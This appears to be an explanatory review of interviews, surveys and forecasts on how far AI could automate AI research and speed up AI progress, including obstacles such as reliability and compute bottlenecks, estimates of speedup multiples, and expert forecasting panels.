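Owen's summary presents a productivity gain of 20–50% as one participant's extremely optimistic upper bound. The participant's own words, quoted later in the report, apply that bound only to AI used as a copilot, while a person still does the work. The same participant thought the real question was when AI would assist labour and when it would replace it, and allowed that agents might bring a sudden acceleration. It would therefore be wrong to cite 50% as a ceiling on what AI can do for research.

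This disagreement is fairly narrow compared with that in surveys whose respondents give dates decades apart, partly because the question covers only five years. That is too short a period to reveal most of what divides the survey respondents, such as whether AI will ever choose research directions well.

### Five obstacles to automation

Owen identified five obstacles in participants' explanations of what made their work hard to automate. For each obstacle, he also noted how many of the participants who raised it expected AI to improve substantially on it within five years.

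**Reliability** came up in four interviews, and two of the four participants expected it to improve substantially. One concern was that a bad score from an agent is hard to interpret, because it could mean a bad idea or a botched implementation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory has an agent test 100 ideas, 20 of which would work. If the agent botches one implementation in five, and a botched implementation always looks like a failed idea, the laboratory gets 16 successes and 84 failures, including four good ideas. Finding those four could mean checking all 84. Another participant added that human engineers can explain their code, whereas AI explanations were weaker and less closely tied to what the code was meant to do, which makes checking even slower.

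**Open-ended planning** also came up four times, and again two people expected substantial improvement. One participant gave the example of asking an agent to raise a model's score on a test from 75% to the 80% the team needs, without telling it how. The agent would first have to work out what to do, which might be to get better data, try a different training method or look more closely at the errors. This participant expected such requests to be much more common than well-specified ones and harder to automate.

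Three people raised **long-context reasoning**, and one of them expected it to improve substantially. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and companies were advertising windows of millions of tokens, enough for a whole code repository. One participant objected that being able to take in a long text doesn't mean a model can use it well. A model could have every file of a training system in its window and still miss that a change in one file breaks an assumption in another.

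Two participants mentioned **deep reasoning**, and neither predicted substantial improvement. One gave the example of designing code in CUDA, the platform for programming Nvidia's chips. The designer must organise the computation in a way that covers most of what researchers want to do and also suits the hardware, so each decision has consequences in several places. The participant found GPT-4's reasoning "a little bit too shallow" for this.

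Participants also raised **novelty** twice, and none predicted substantial improvement. One pointed to training methods that work only at very large scale. An AI system would have no earlier success on small models to learn from, and a researcher could not test the idea cheaply first. A related difficulty is that much practical knowledge, such as how to deal with problems in a large computing cluster, never appears in research papers.

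Owen links open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty to creating hypotheses and analysing results, which helps explain why he rated high-level planning and analysis as harder to automate. Problems with reliability and long-context reasoning also hinder ordinary coding. The evidence that participants expected the obstacles to coding to be overcome first is limited to what two people said about deep reasoning and two about novelty.

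The list is also dated, because the interviews predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the coding agents that researchers now use. GPT-4, the model whose reasoning seemed too shallow, came out in March 2023. The list is still a useful description of what research demands, but it doesn't show what AI lacks today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI.

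Some participants named practical obstacles that could remain even if AI were capable enough. Three mentioned a compute bottleneck. Agents need computing power, especially if they run their own experiments, and a laboratory might prefer to use its spare capacity for experiments and larger models. Two said that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results. One of them argued that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of doing good research on something new. Better models are less likely to remove this second obstacle, because even perfect code would not give the researcher that understanding.

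### Sparse attention and a CUDA bug

The longest part of the interview was about two sample tasks, which Owen took from tests that other people were still developing for AI agents. He chose them because they resembled real research and were too hard for the AI systems of 2024, but easier than solving an open research problem.

The first was the sparse-attention task used earlier as an example of full automation. It represented tasks that involve implementing well-defined experiments.

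The second task, which stood for debugging in general, was to fix a concurrency error involving CUDA streams. A stream is a queue of operations that a chip carries out in order. Programmers often use several streams at once so that the chip can, for example, copy the next batch of data into memory while it computes on the current one. If nothing makes the computation wait for the copy to finish, it may read the memory too early and use the wrong numbers. Whether this happens can depend on tiny differences in timing, so the same program may work on one run and fail on the next.

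| If agents could do this kind of work | Would significantly speed up AI research | Would make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing well-defined experiments | 5 | 3 |
| Debugging errors | 6 | 2 |

Six of the eight thought that automating one or both kinds of work would substantially affect their own work, for example by taking over half or more of their hours. They were judging the effect of agents that could do this kind of work in general. An agent that passed the sparse-attention test might have learned only that one change and still fail at most other experiments, so it would not necessarily have the same effect. One participant pointed out that "well-defined" can mean either that the agent's training data contains similar examples, which is unlikely for new research, or that the agent gets the same documentation as a human researcher.

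For this reason, several participants wanted the tests to cover many different code bases and bugs. One suggested splitting the attention task into perhaps 15 steps and scoring each one separately. If an agent gets each of 15 steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task only 46% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 86% of the time. Scoring only complete successes would miss much of the early progress, while scoring only single steps would make the agent look far more reliable than it is.

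The debugging task raised a similar problem. Three participants said that errors with an explicit message may be much easier to fix than errors that let a program run smoothly but give wrong results. One of the sceptics thought an agent that could find errors of the second kind would be "infinitely more useful". But three participants thought that speeding up even fairly easy debugging could make a significant difference, because simple errors slow everyone down.

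The two people who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that agents able to pass these tests would speed up research much. Owen notes that they may have expected the same improvements in AI as everyone else but thought them less useful. The group therefore disagreed about when capable agents would arrive and also about whether implementation is what holds research back, which a better agent can't settle.

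Owen reports that six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level soon. The typical participant thus thought such agents would transform their work but did not expect them soon. If the agents arrive early, participants will have been wrong about the timing, but their belief about the effect on their work will still need to be tested.

### What "60% of my time" is worth

The participant who had spent a month on variants of sparse attention gave the most concrete estimate. They said an agent that could implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. This is the same share as in the earlier example of an attention project, so the project would go only 2.5 times faster even if the agent's work took no time.

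This is the maximum speedup implied by the estimate if the rest of the project stays the same, and the real gain would probably be smaller. If writing instructions for the agent and checking its work took a quarter of the time that implementation used to take, the 60 hours of implementation in every 100 would shrink to 15 instead of zero, and the speedup would be 100/55, or about 1.8.

Another participant thought that the same kind of agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If that means saving three days out of 65 working days (about three months), the project goes 65/62 times as fast, or about 5% faster. The same conversion works for the other answers.

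| Answer | Share of working time saved | Speedup of the project |
|---|---|---|
| "Hours or days in a multi-month project" (taken as 3 days in 65) | 5% | 1.05× |
| Copilot-style assistance adds 20–50% to productivity | 17–33% | 1.2–1.5× |
| Debugging is 70% of coding time (if coding is half of all work) | 35% | at most 1.5× |
| Agents do half of current work | 50% | at most 2× |
| "60% of my time" | 60% | at most 2.5× |

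The third row relies on an assumption because the participant gave debugging as a share of coding time, not of all working time. After conversion, all the figures are well below a tenfold speedup, and some are closer together than their labels suggest. The pessimist's upper limit for a copilot is a 1.5-fold speedup, while the optimists' agents, doing half of the work, would make a project at most twice as fast.

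The two participants who estimated 1.05 and 2.5 could both be right. One had a project that mostly involved implementing known methods. The other thought that the sample task was not very complex and that writing new code by hand was part of the research. The same agent could therefore greatly change one researcher's work and barely affect a colleague's. Its effect on a whole laboratory would depend on which researcher's work was holding up the important results, and eight interviews cannot show that.

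The ceiling of 2.5 also assumes that a project always needs the same mix of coding and other work. METR (2026) drops this assumption in a July note on researchers at Anthropic. In its model, a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, and the elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one can make up for less of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the ceiling still applies. At an elasticity of one, making coding s times faster multiplies total output by s to the power of coding's original share of time, so there is no upper limit. If that share is 60%, making coding ten times faster raises output about 4 times, compared with 2.2 times under the fixed mix. A researcher might substitute coding for other work by running fifty small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. METR does not know which elasticity is right for AI research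 and tries a range of values.

Five of Owen's participants, when asked how they would track automation, suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools. This has also proved difficult. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median reported increase was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work. METR suspects that people use AI for less important tasks that it makes easier, such as building an interactive data dashboard that a researcher could have managed without. Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points, and they were judging work they had just done, whereas Owen's participants had to estimate how much time a system they had never used would save.

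## Forethought's interviews on a fully automated laboratory

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, interviewed five researchers in March 2024 and published their answers a year later in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to suppose that AI had fully automated a laboratory and to estimate how much faster AI would then improve. All five worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The AI Impacts surveys probably reach too few such people.

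### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought asked participants to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Forethought counts this as 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour. The copies could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet, and the company could move them between jobs. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing only as fast as it had over the previous several years. The copies would run on extra machines, so they would not reduce the computing power available for experiments.

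In the earlier example of an attention project, AI sped up the coding but people still needed 40 hours for everything else. The copies remove that limit because they also choose the ideas, design the experiments and interpret the results. They are no more skilled than the people they replace, so a company with mediocre research taste would have far more time to think, but its taste would not improve.

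The interviewer first asked about a real project that had taken the participant at least a month, and how long it would take with the copies. The interviewer then asked how long it would take to make the overall AI progress that would normally need 3, 10 or 30 years. Whenever a participant named a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether abundant labour could get around it. The interviewer then listed possible gains the participant had not yet mentioned, such as experiments without bugs. This list may have made participants more optimistic, although the interviewer also kept asking for more bottlenecks.

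### From 1.5 to 20 times faster

Dividing the years of normal progress by the years each researcher thought they would take gives a multiple.

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Normal progress, and time needed with the copies | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5×; 2–2.5×; 3× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
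| 4 | 10× | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10×; 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3×; 5–10× |

Forethought summarises these answers as a range of 2 to 20, but Researcher 1's answer for the shortest period is only 1.5. The 20 came from Researcher 3, and nobody else went above 10. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up to the interviews, gives a geometric mean of 5, which is less affected by one very high figure than an ordinary average. Without Researcher 3, it would be between 3 and 4. These researchers thought that 900 times the labour would increase speed by a much smaller factor.

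The researchers also disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down after the copies arrived. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to take about four months and the next seven to take 2.7 to 3.7 years, only about twice the normal pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the opposite, a slow start and a speedup that grew over time. Researcher 5's lower estimate can't be quite right, because it gives exactly one year for both three and ten years of progress. These are rough numbers given in conversation, and Researcher 4 stressed having "very wide bars" around them.

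Participants argued for both patterns. One thought the copies would use up the readily available improvements, after which new algorithms would help less and less without more computing power. Another expected a paradigm shift within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such a shift would encourage exploratory research, which abundant labour would make much faster. Both arguments seem plausible, but the second depends on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

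All these multiples describe AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from bigger computers. The copies don't speed up that part, so algorithms and data would have to improve even faster than the table shows.

### Waiting for experiments

Most participants said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast would still wait ten days for a ten-day training run, though it would have 300 days' worth of thinking time. One participant said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so extra labour would not bring enormous speedups. Another could name many possible improvements, from the model's architecture to its training data, but would still need computing power to test each one.

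Ten years of AI progress normally comes with ten years of growth in computing power. If the copies made the same progress in two years, they would have only two years of that growth.

The estimates for single projects reflect how much the researchers thought experiments could be sped up. If the copies made the labour almost instant, Researcher 1's speedup of 1.5 would mean that the copies could not cut about two-thirds of the project's original time. Researcher 4's tenfold speedup would leave only a tenth. The two may have had very different projects in mind, but they also disagreed about experiments. Researcher 4 thought that running them at smaller scales would speed things up "massively", while Researcher 1 put the gain at 5%.

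Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, described a similar limit on the Dwarkesh Podcast at about the same time. He called most laboratories "somewhat compute bound" and guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. He also asked why laboratories did not add hundreds or thousands of engineers if they lacked engineering labour. Part of the reason is that large teams are hard to coordinate, so the lack of such hiring doesn't prove that computing power is the constraint. Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said on the same podcast that a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck for his team.

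Less formal evidence also suggests that computing power limits some kinds of research more than others. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reports a Twitter poll in which the median answer was that ten times the computing power would make research 1.2 to 2 times faster. In a separate poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that both groups do less compute-intensive work than researchers at the leading companies, which would fit Douglas's much higher figure.

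Some kinds of AI would also have to wait for physical data or test results. One participant pointed out that robotics lacks real-world data, and that work on protein folding or controlling fusion reactors needs physical tests to confirm progress. In those fields, the best use of the copies might be to design laboratories that produce results faster.

### Fewer bugs, better designs, better priorities

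The researchers also estimated how much the copies could gain from four specific improvements. The first three columns of figures below show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, and the last shows how much faster the whole project would go.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
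| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 1.5–2× | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster | Little difference |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

**Bugs.** The spread from 5% to fivefold partly reflects different ideas of what a bug is. In the narrow sense, it is a coding error. Fixing coding errors doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run, and large experiments lose little time to them because researchers have usually tested the code at a small scale first. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, tends to produce more of these errors, so it would benefit more from fixing them. In a wider sense, a bug can be a confused question that a researcher recognises only after seeing the results. One participant thought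 that avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal. That seems right, since an experiment that addresses the wrong question wastes as much computing power as one with broken code. But avoiding these mistakes is a matter of better experiment design, so the first two columns overlap.

One sceptic argued that many researchers already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments offer only limited guidance about what to try next. A participant's "gut reaction" was that near-perfect experiment design would not be much better than what competent researchers already do.

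On the other side, one participant suggested that a few experiments might produce most of the value. If 5 experiments in 100 account for most of a laboratory's progress, a modest improvement in picking them could be worth more than a large improvement in running the other 95. Another suggestion was that the copies could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. The disagreement is about whether more thought can identify the valuable experiments in advance. Even 900 times as much thinking would not identify them if the necessary information can come only from experiments that nobody has run yet.

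The copies could also watch every experiment continuously and stop the unpromising ones to save computing power. However, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters, and found that their ranking often changed as training went on. An AI researcher that always stopped the run in second place would therefore sometimes stop the one that would have finished first.

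**Allocation of resources.** Researchers 3 and 4 gave similar answers on bugs and design but very different ones here. The argument for small gains was that companies already work hard to keep their chips busy, especially in large runs. The argument for large gains was mainly that teams pursue projects of doubtful value and executives can't absorb everything they need to know. A company of AI workers might avoid some of these problems, for instance because many of the workers would be copies of the same model. Yet the participant who made this argument also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already run despite these problems. More workers can also create new problems, and one comment was that the copies might spend their time reviewing one another's code, as engineers do in growing companies.

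The researchers' direct answers are safer to use than the products of their separate gains, because multiplying can count some savings twice. An experiment that is ten times smaller, for example, has less computing time for bugs to waste, so the gains from smaller experiments and fewer bugs overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's gains and got a geometric mean of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct answers, and they say that the products are typically much higher. Not every researcher fits this pattern. Researcher 1's four gains multiply to about 1.9, well within the range of their direct answers. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5 at most, which is less than their direct answers of 3 to 10, so this person must have expected other gains, perhaps from better ideas. Researcher 3's multiply to somewhere between 400 and 20,000, compared with a direct answer of 20.

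### When small experiments mislead

Running small experiments is the most obvious way to cope with a shortage of computing power. Companies already run many of them, and the time needed to write the code often limits how many they can run. If copies of an AI system wrote the code almost instantly, a laboratory could test far more ideas with little computing power. Forethought therefore expects larger gains for small experiments than for large ones. How much this helps depends on whether the results of small experiments hold for large models.

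Small experiments can fail to show that an idea works at larger scale. One participant gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on those models might have dropped it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the more general point that improvements whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small models, so researchers may have to use a lot of computing power before they can recognise them.

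A small experiment can also favour a bad idea. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some optimisers that use only the direction of each suggested adjustment, not its size, beat the standard method, AdamW, in smaller models trained on large batches of text, but lost that advantage in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that even the best alternatives to AdamW trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast, and that their lead had shrunk as the models grew. Researcher 2 had guessed that tweaks to optimisers could bring a twofold speedup. The copies might discover something better than these 11 methods, but the results so far give little reason to expect a speedup that large.

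Extra labour would help with part of this. Many advantages that earlier papers claimed for new optimisers vanished once the researchers tuned every method with equal care. The copies would do this tedious tuning well, though it also uses computing power. They could also test an idea at several sizes and extrapolate. One participant thought AI might have "better-calibrated intuitions" than people about what to try at large scale, and another suggested choosing the smallest scale that still gives most of the information.

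But extrapolation fails when the trend breaks. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that changes which help small models can hurt large ones, and that researchers never know whether a trend will hold. He therefore thought laboratories had to keep training big models while looking for cheaper methods. MiniMax had the same experience with its attention project. The copies could greatly reduce the number of large experiments a laboratory needs, but probably not to zero.

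### Ways around the bottleneck

Some useful work needs little computing power. One participant mentioned writing prompts and building scaffolding, the programs that let a model use tools and divide up a task. Fine-tuning also uses only a small fraction of a company's computing power. A shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips, so the copies could produce many specialised models.

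A more ambitious proposal was to have most of the copies work on scientific problems and train the next model on what they wrote. If a large group of copies reasons better than any single copy, the next model could learn to match the group, and a group of those models could do better still. The copies would provide the data, but each new model would still need a training run, so this loop could not run as fast as the copies think.

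Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of computing power would stop rapid progress only if it blocked every such route. The essay also notes that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same machines.

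An obvious objection is that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that their number stays fixed because the largest models keep growing. Forethought answers that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a strong argument against the claim that progress depends only on the number of near-full-size experiments. It is a weaker guide to the interview scenario, because experiments also became far larger over that decade, and researchers may have learned things from the new sizes that they could not have learned from any number of small runs.

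In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total computing power as a normal AI company, but a fifth of the staff, nobody above the present median in ability, and one week to do what a normal company does in a year. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. If so, they argue, a company with many more staff, all of them excellent and 50 times as fast, should achieve far more than a normal one. Greenblatt's best guess is that it would make about 20 times as much progress in algorithms.

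Their comparison exposes an inconsistency in thinking that slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would hardly help. But the two cases need not be symmetrical, an objection they discuss. For example, a farmer who loses nearly all the water for a wheat field loses most of the crop, while a hundred times as much water adds little. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because it has already absorbed a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012. That increase shows that more computing power keeps helping, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when labour multiplies and computing power doesn't, which is what the five researchers had to judge.

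### The limits of the thought experiment

Forethought found the participants through its authors' professional networks and says that they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Their estimates are therefore probably higher than those of the whole field. The estimates also may not be fully independent. One participant was glad to hear that others had also named computing power as a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". If the interviewer mentioned the others' answers before asking for estimates, they could have influenced the estimates.

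One participant objected that the assumption that AI will have human skills at 30 times the speed is convenient but unlikely to hold. Real systems would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If they were excellent at coding but bad at choosing experiments, choosing experiments would limit the project's speed, as in the earlier example. If they had better research taste than anyone at the company, the estimates could be too low, because the interviews assumed copies of researchers that were no better than the originals.

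Holding the growth of computing power fixed probably lowers the estimates too. Participants expected that a company with so much labour would use it to design better chips, or to earn money to buy more. One imagined the AI workers becoming rich enough to buy chip companies. But new factories take time to build, so the assumption would matter more over ten years than over one.

Giving the copies free machines has the opposite effect, because a real company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. It might also prefer to rent some of the researchers out to customers. It would still need people to maintain buildings and meet outside partners, even though the scenario's laboratory is described as fully automated.

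The assumption that the copies arrive suddenly is harder to correct for. Participants compared the imagined company's progress with the pace in early 2024. According to the Forethought follow-up, weaker AI systems may make many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, leaving fewer for the copies to find. A company that already has AI write most of its code has made some of these improvements, so full automation could speed up its progress by less than the interviews suggest.

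## Forecasts of faster AI research by experts and superforecasters

Forethought asked five researchers how fast AI would improve once a laboratory had automated everything, but not how likely that was or when it might happen. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They also estimated what the chance would be if AI passed a given test of research ability. Comparing the two estimates shows how much passing the test would change the forecast.

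### Six years of growth in two

The organisers measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The growth in effective compute from an older model to a more capable newer one is how many times the older model's computing power a hypothetical team would need to match the newer one. The team would have only the algorithms of the older model's time, and about three months to adapt them to larger machines. If the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

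Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. Suppose it grew by a factor of g in each of those six years, which makes g⁶ in total. If it now grows by a factor of h a year, two years bring h². The forecast comes true if

h² ≥ g⁶, which means h ≥ g³.

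Progress that used to take a year would therefore have to take four months, which means the yearly growth factor has to be cubed, not tripled. If effective compute used to grow tenfold each year (a round number for illustration), it would now have to grow a thousandfold.

As with Forethought's multiples, part of the growth comes from bigger computers. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster than before, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up. If computing power keeps its old pace, a laboratory that only triples the speed of its research on algorithms would fail the test. To bring the average up to three, algorithms must improve five times as fast as before if they and computing power used to contribute equally to the growth, or seven times as fast if computing power used to contribute two-thirds.

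Four of Forethought's five researchers gave a multiple of three or more for the first few years, so they would apparently expect a fully automated laboratory to meet the threshold. Participants in the pilot also had to judge whether AI would fully automate a laboratory in time. The two-year period must end before 2029, so the latest one that counts begins in January 2027. If progress in 2027 were normal, five years' worth would have to occur in 2028.

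No single benchmark can compare models that differ so much in ability, so the organisers imagined a panel of experts who would judge when two models performed equally well, based on the models' economic value. METR says some participants' written explanations suggest they understood the concepts differently, which means the answers may not all be about exactly the same event.

### What success on research tasks would change

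| Supposition | Experts' chance of a threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| AI beats humans on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

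RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research ability, has seven machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 or making a piece of chip code run faster. Each problem comes with working code to improve. A score of 0 matches the performance of that code, and 1 matches a result that human experts achieved. Participants considered a score of 1.4, which one of them described as roughly the average of the best human scores.

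They would learn little from this result, partly because many already expected it by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Forecasts should change only in response to unexpected results, so the participants' indifference to RE-Bench doesn't show that they thought its tasks unimportant.

Some participants had doubts about the tasks themselves. One cited Owen's interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up research, and thought RE-Bench measured neither well. Another expected developers to train models to the test to some extent, even if unintentionally, which would raise scores without giving the models a broad skill.

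METR thinks the contrast between the two suppositions partly supports the idea that success on longer tasks predicts the ability to automate AI research. But besides being longer than a RE-Bench task, a month-long project requires the researcher to decide what to try and when a result is convincing, without a ready-made score to improve. This difference probably matters more than length, since an AI that could code for a month from a detailed plan would still need people to write the plan.

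It is strange, then, that success at month-long projects moved the experts' median by only half a point. A standard rule of probability helps to show what such an answer would mean. Let A be a threefold acceleration and C success at month-long projects. A consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

P(A) = P(A if C) × P(C) + P(A if not C) × (1 − P(C)).

A forecaster who gave the experts' median answers would put P(A) at 20% and P(A if C) at 20.5%. If they gave the projects a 50% chance of success, they would have to put the chance of acceleration without that success at 19.5%. They would then consider the projects almost irrelevant to the speed of research, which seems unlikely for someone who follows the field. If they were 95% sure of success, the chance of acceleration without it could be as low as 10.5%. They might then think the projects matter a lot, but success would barely change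 their forecast because they already expected it.

A superforecaster who answered 8% and 18% can't have been so confident, because under the rule, those answers imply a chance of success of at most 44%. The original gap between the groups may therefore have come largely from different expectations about what AI would soon be able to do. This fits METR's conclusion that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration.

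Medians need not follow the rule, however. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and fifth, so the three most confident experts could have doubled their estimates without changing it. METR calls some of the aggregate figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The deadline may also have lowered the estimates, since an AI that first managed such projects late in 2027 would have little time left to speed up research.

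The experts thought acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They seem to have believed that even if an AI could complete a month-long project, the work left to people could still limit progress. The pilot did not establish what that work is, but choosing which projects to start is an obvious candidate.

These results come from very few people, who were not a sample of AI researchers. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three had done research in machine learning. All had some experience of forecasting AI. METR calls the results suggestive and wanted to explore the disagreements further before running a larger survey.

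Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences of faster progress. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The median expert put the chance of each event above 18%, while the median superforecaster put it below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

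### A larger panel with less direct questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists the panel's experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts are economists or work on policy, and only 20 work at one of five leading AI companies, so a forecast by LEAP's "median expert" is not the opinion of a typical AI researcher.

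The mix of professions may matter less than expected. The Institute compared pairs of professional groups on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. But these comparisons come from the first three survey waves, which covered general progress, science and adoption, so they don't show that economists and AI researchers agree about how to automate AI research.

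Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about AI research. The main questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are about proxies for the speed of research, which are things that might change if AI sped research up.

| Proxy in Wave 4 | Starting value | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | About 7% | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 |
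| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% by the end of 2040 |
| Market value per employee of top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030; $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Capacity of the world's very large data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

Most of these figures provide little information about research without further assumptions. A company's value per employee could rise because AI had taken over its researchers' work, or because investors were paying too much for its shares. The panel's written explanations included both kinds of reason. The forecast for data centres is somewhat relevant to the compute bottleneck because it implies that capacity will grow by about 17% a year, but it covers all very large data centres, not only those that AI laboratories use for experiments.

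The programming test is the closest of the four to research, though it measures only part of implementation. It also provided the quickest check on the panel's forecasts, because soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, the score the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

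The set had only 15 problems, however, so each was worth almost seven points. According to a note under the Institute's summary, the four leading models had each solved one problem when the panel received the question, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58% for its underlying success rate. The panel was probably too cautious, but one result on 15 problems can't show that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks. The forecast itself was for the best score on any set, which luck can raise but not lower, so the median for 2026 was too low on that question.

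### Longer tasks, and a slower future

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included METR's time horizon, a measure closer to the pilot's month-long projects. The time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth forecast for the year had already happened.

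The panel also estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' 2030 date is hard to reconcile with their forecast for December. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching it only in 2030 would require growth to slow sharply right after 2026.

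Some panelists may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown. The question format could also have contributed, because panelists answered one question with a length of time and the other with a year. In the AI Impacts surveys, a similar change of wording moved answers by decades.

A working month is about 20 eight-hour days, so going from an eight-hour horizon to a month-long project takes more than four further doublings. Panelists who expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark only in 2030 can hardly have expected it to complete month-long projects reliably by 2027, so LEAP's experts were probably more cautious about research ability than the eight in the pilot.

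The median expert in Wave 8 gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, somewhat later than the latest AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 for AI that can do every task. Under the Institute's definition, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This includes AI researchers, but AI might still be unable to do up to a tenth of their tasks, which could limit the speed of research.

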